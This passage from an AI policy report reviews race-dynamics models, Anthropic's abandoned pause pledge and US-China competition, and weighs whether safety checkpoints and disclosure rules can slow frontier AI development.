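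This threat works less well when progress is hidden. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half of a company's top speed, and rivals see a model only when the company deploys it nine months later. A company that races secretly can gain a lead of four and a half months of work at top speed before anyone responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay before rivals see a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from letting embedded evaluators reveal their internal progress.

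When risk is low, no amount of openness makes restraint last, but when risk is high, companies can sustain it even with long delays. Racing also remains a stable outcome at every delay studied, so evaluators make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that trusted risk assessments might let companies slow down step by step, although any one company could send everyone back to racing.

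*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period when AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets the same research share for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A common rule limited to a 12-month delay lowers the chance only to 47%.

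If every company published its capability findings immediately, companies in the model would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. A delay before publication would bring back part of the race. Gan also finds that extra safety work can lead companies to go faster. If each had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, they would take compute from customers to raise their capability research share from 50% to 75%. Risk would still fall, but only to about 54%. This supports the AI Futures Project's idea of combining a minimum share for safety with one for customers, which would prevent companies from taking that compute from customers.

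These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's worked example, then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The companies in the model also earn nothing from serving customers along the way, which makes them more willing to give up customers than a real company would be.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game, played by people, in which unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money but raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks. A company's board may behave differently, particularly when the public bears most of the danger, but the result is still a reason not to let a checkpoint put one company far behind its rivals.

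### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

These models suggest that a company will find it hard to pause development alone. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic's main justification for its new policy was that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Anthropic warned in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time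 that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is good evidence of competitive pressure because Anthropic had staked part of its reputation on the pledge. But it comes from Anthropic's own explanation, and the company has an interest in blaming its rivals. Anthropic also blamed politics. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes it as saying that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while safety discussions had made little progress at the federal level.

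Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that view. Anthropic's decision to ease its restrictions makes it hard to rely on voluntary checkpoints when they matter most. A promise to stop only if its main rivals also stopped would be easier for a company to keep, but someone would have to verify that the rivals had stopped.

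### Would limits hand China the lead?

A national law can bind every American developer but not their Chinese competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead in raw capability. If American developers stopped completely, it thinks China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current gap, because much of China's progress comes from copying the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the US.

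These estimates imply that without new American work to copy, Chinese developers would move at a third to two thirds of the American pace. A one-month halt to US research would then shorten the American lead by about 10 to 20 days. If Chinese developers could match the American pace on their own, the lead would shrink by the whole month. A review that delays a release but lets research continue would shorten the lead by less in either case, and might even extend it, because Chinese developers would get the new model to copy a month later.

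The case against limits is that even a few months' delay could matter if AI brings a large military or economic advantage, and that the US may not be able to regain speed after slowing down. Chips can go back to research quickly, but staff may have left and investors may have moved their money. ITIF also argues that compute taxes would weaken American leadership while doing little to slow AI worldwide. The Trump administration is among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

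The same work warns that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they think falling behind would be worse. It also predicts that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. China might also adopt similar limits, since it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe. American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they raced to build a very powerful model, China could steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might leave the US further ahead when it mattered. The project accepts that acting alone gives a year or so of extra time at most, whereas an international agreement could give years or even decades.

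The disagreement is partly about facts that governments could investigate, such as how much Chinese developers depend on American models and how easily they could steal one. It is also about whether a future administration would lift the limits in time. The project would relax its limit on risk if China accelerated, and tighten it if China regulated too. This would give American companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress, so CAISI should make the comparison itself. It could test the Chinese models that anyone can download, but not those that Chinese companies keep private.

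Disclosure raises a narrower concern than a halt does, mainly that rivals could copy recent breakthroughs. Fist and colleagues think some of these should stay secret, especially where foreign companies have nothing comparable. A reward for published safety research can allow the same exception. Everyone is a little safer if a Chinese developer copies a method for detecting deception. But if the method also makes a model much more capable, examiners could let the company that developed it withhold the details that increase capability and still reward it for publishing the rest.

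Hidden progress is an even bigger obstacle between countries than between companies. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the US and China, where neither government can place an evaluator inside the other's laboratories. Until each side can see what the other is building, a US scheme has to work without Chinese cooperation. That favours short reviews over long pauses, and publishing safety methods over publishing everything.
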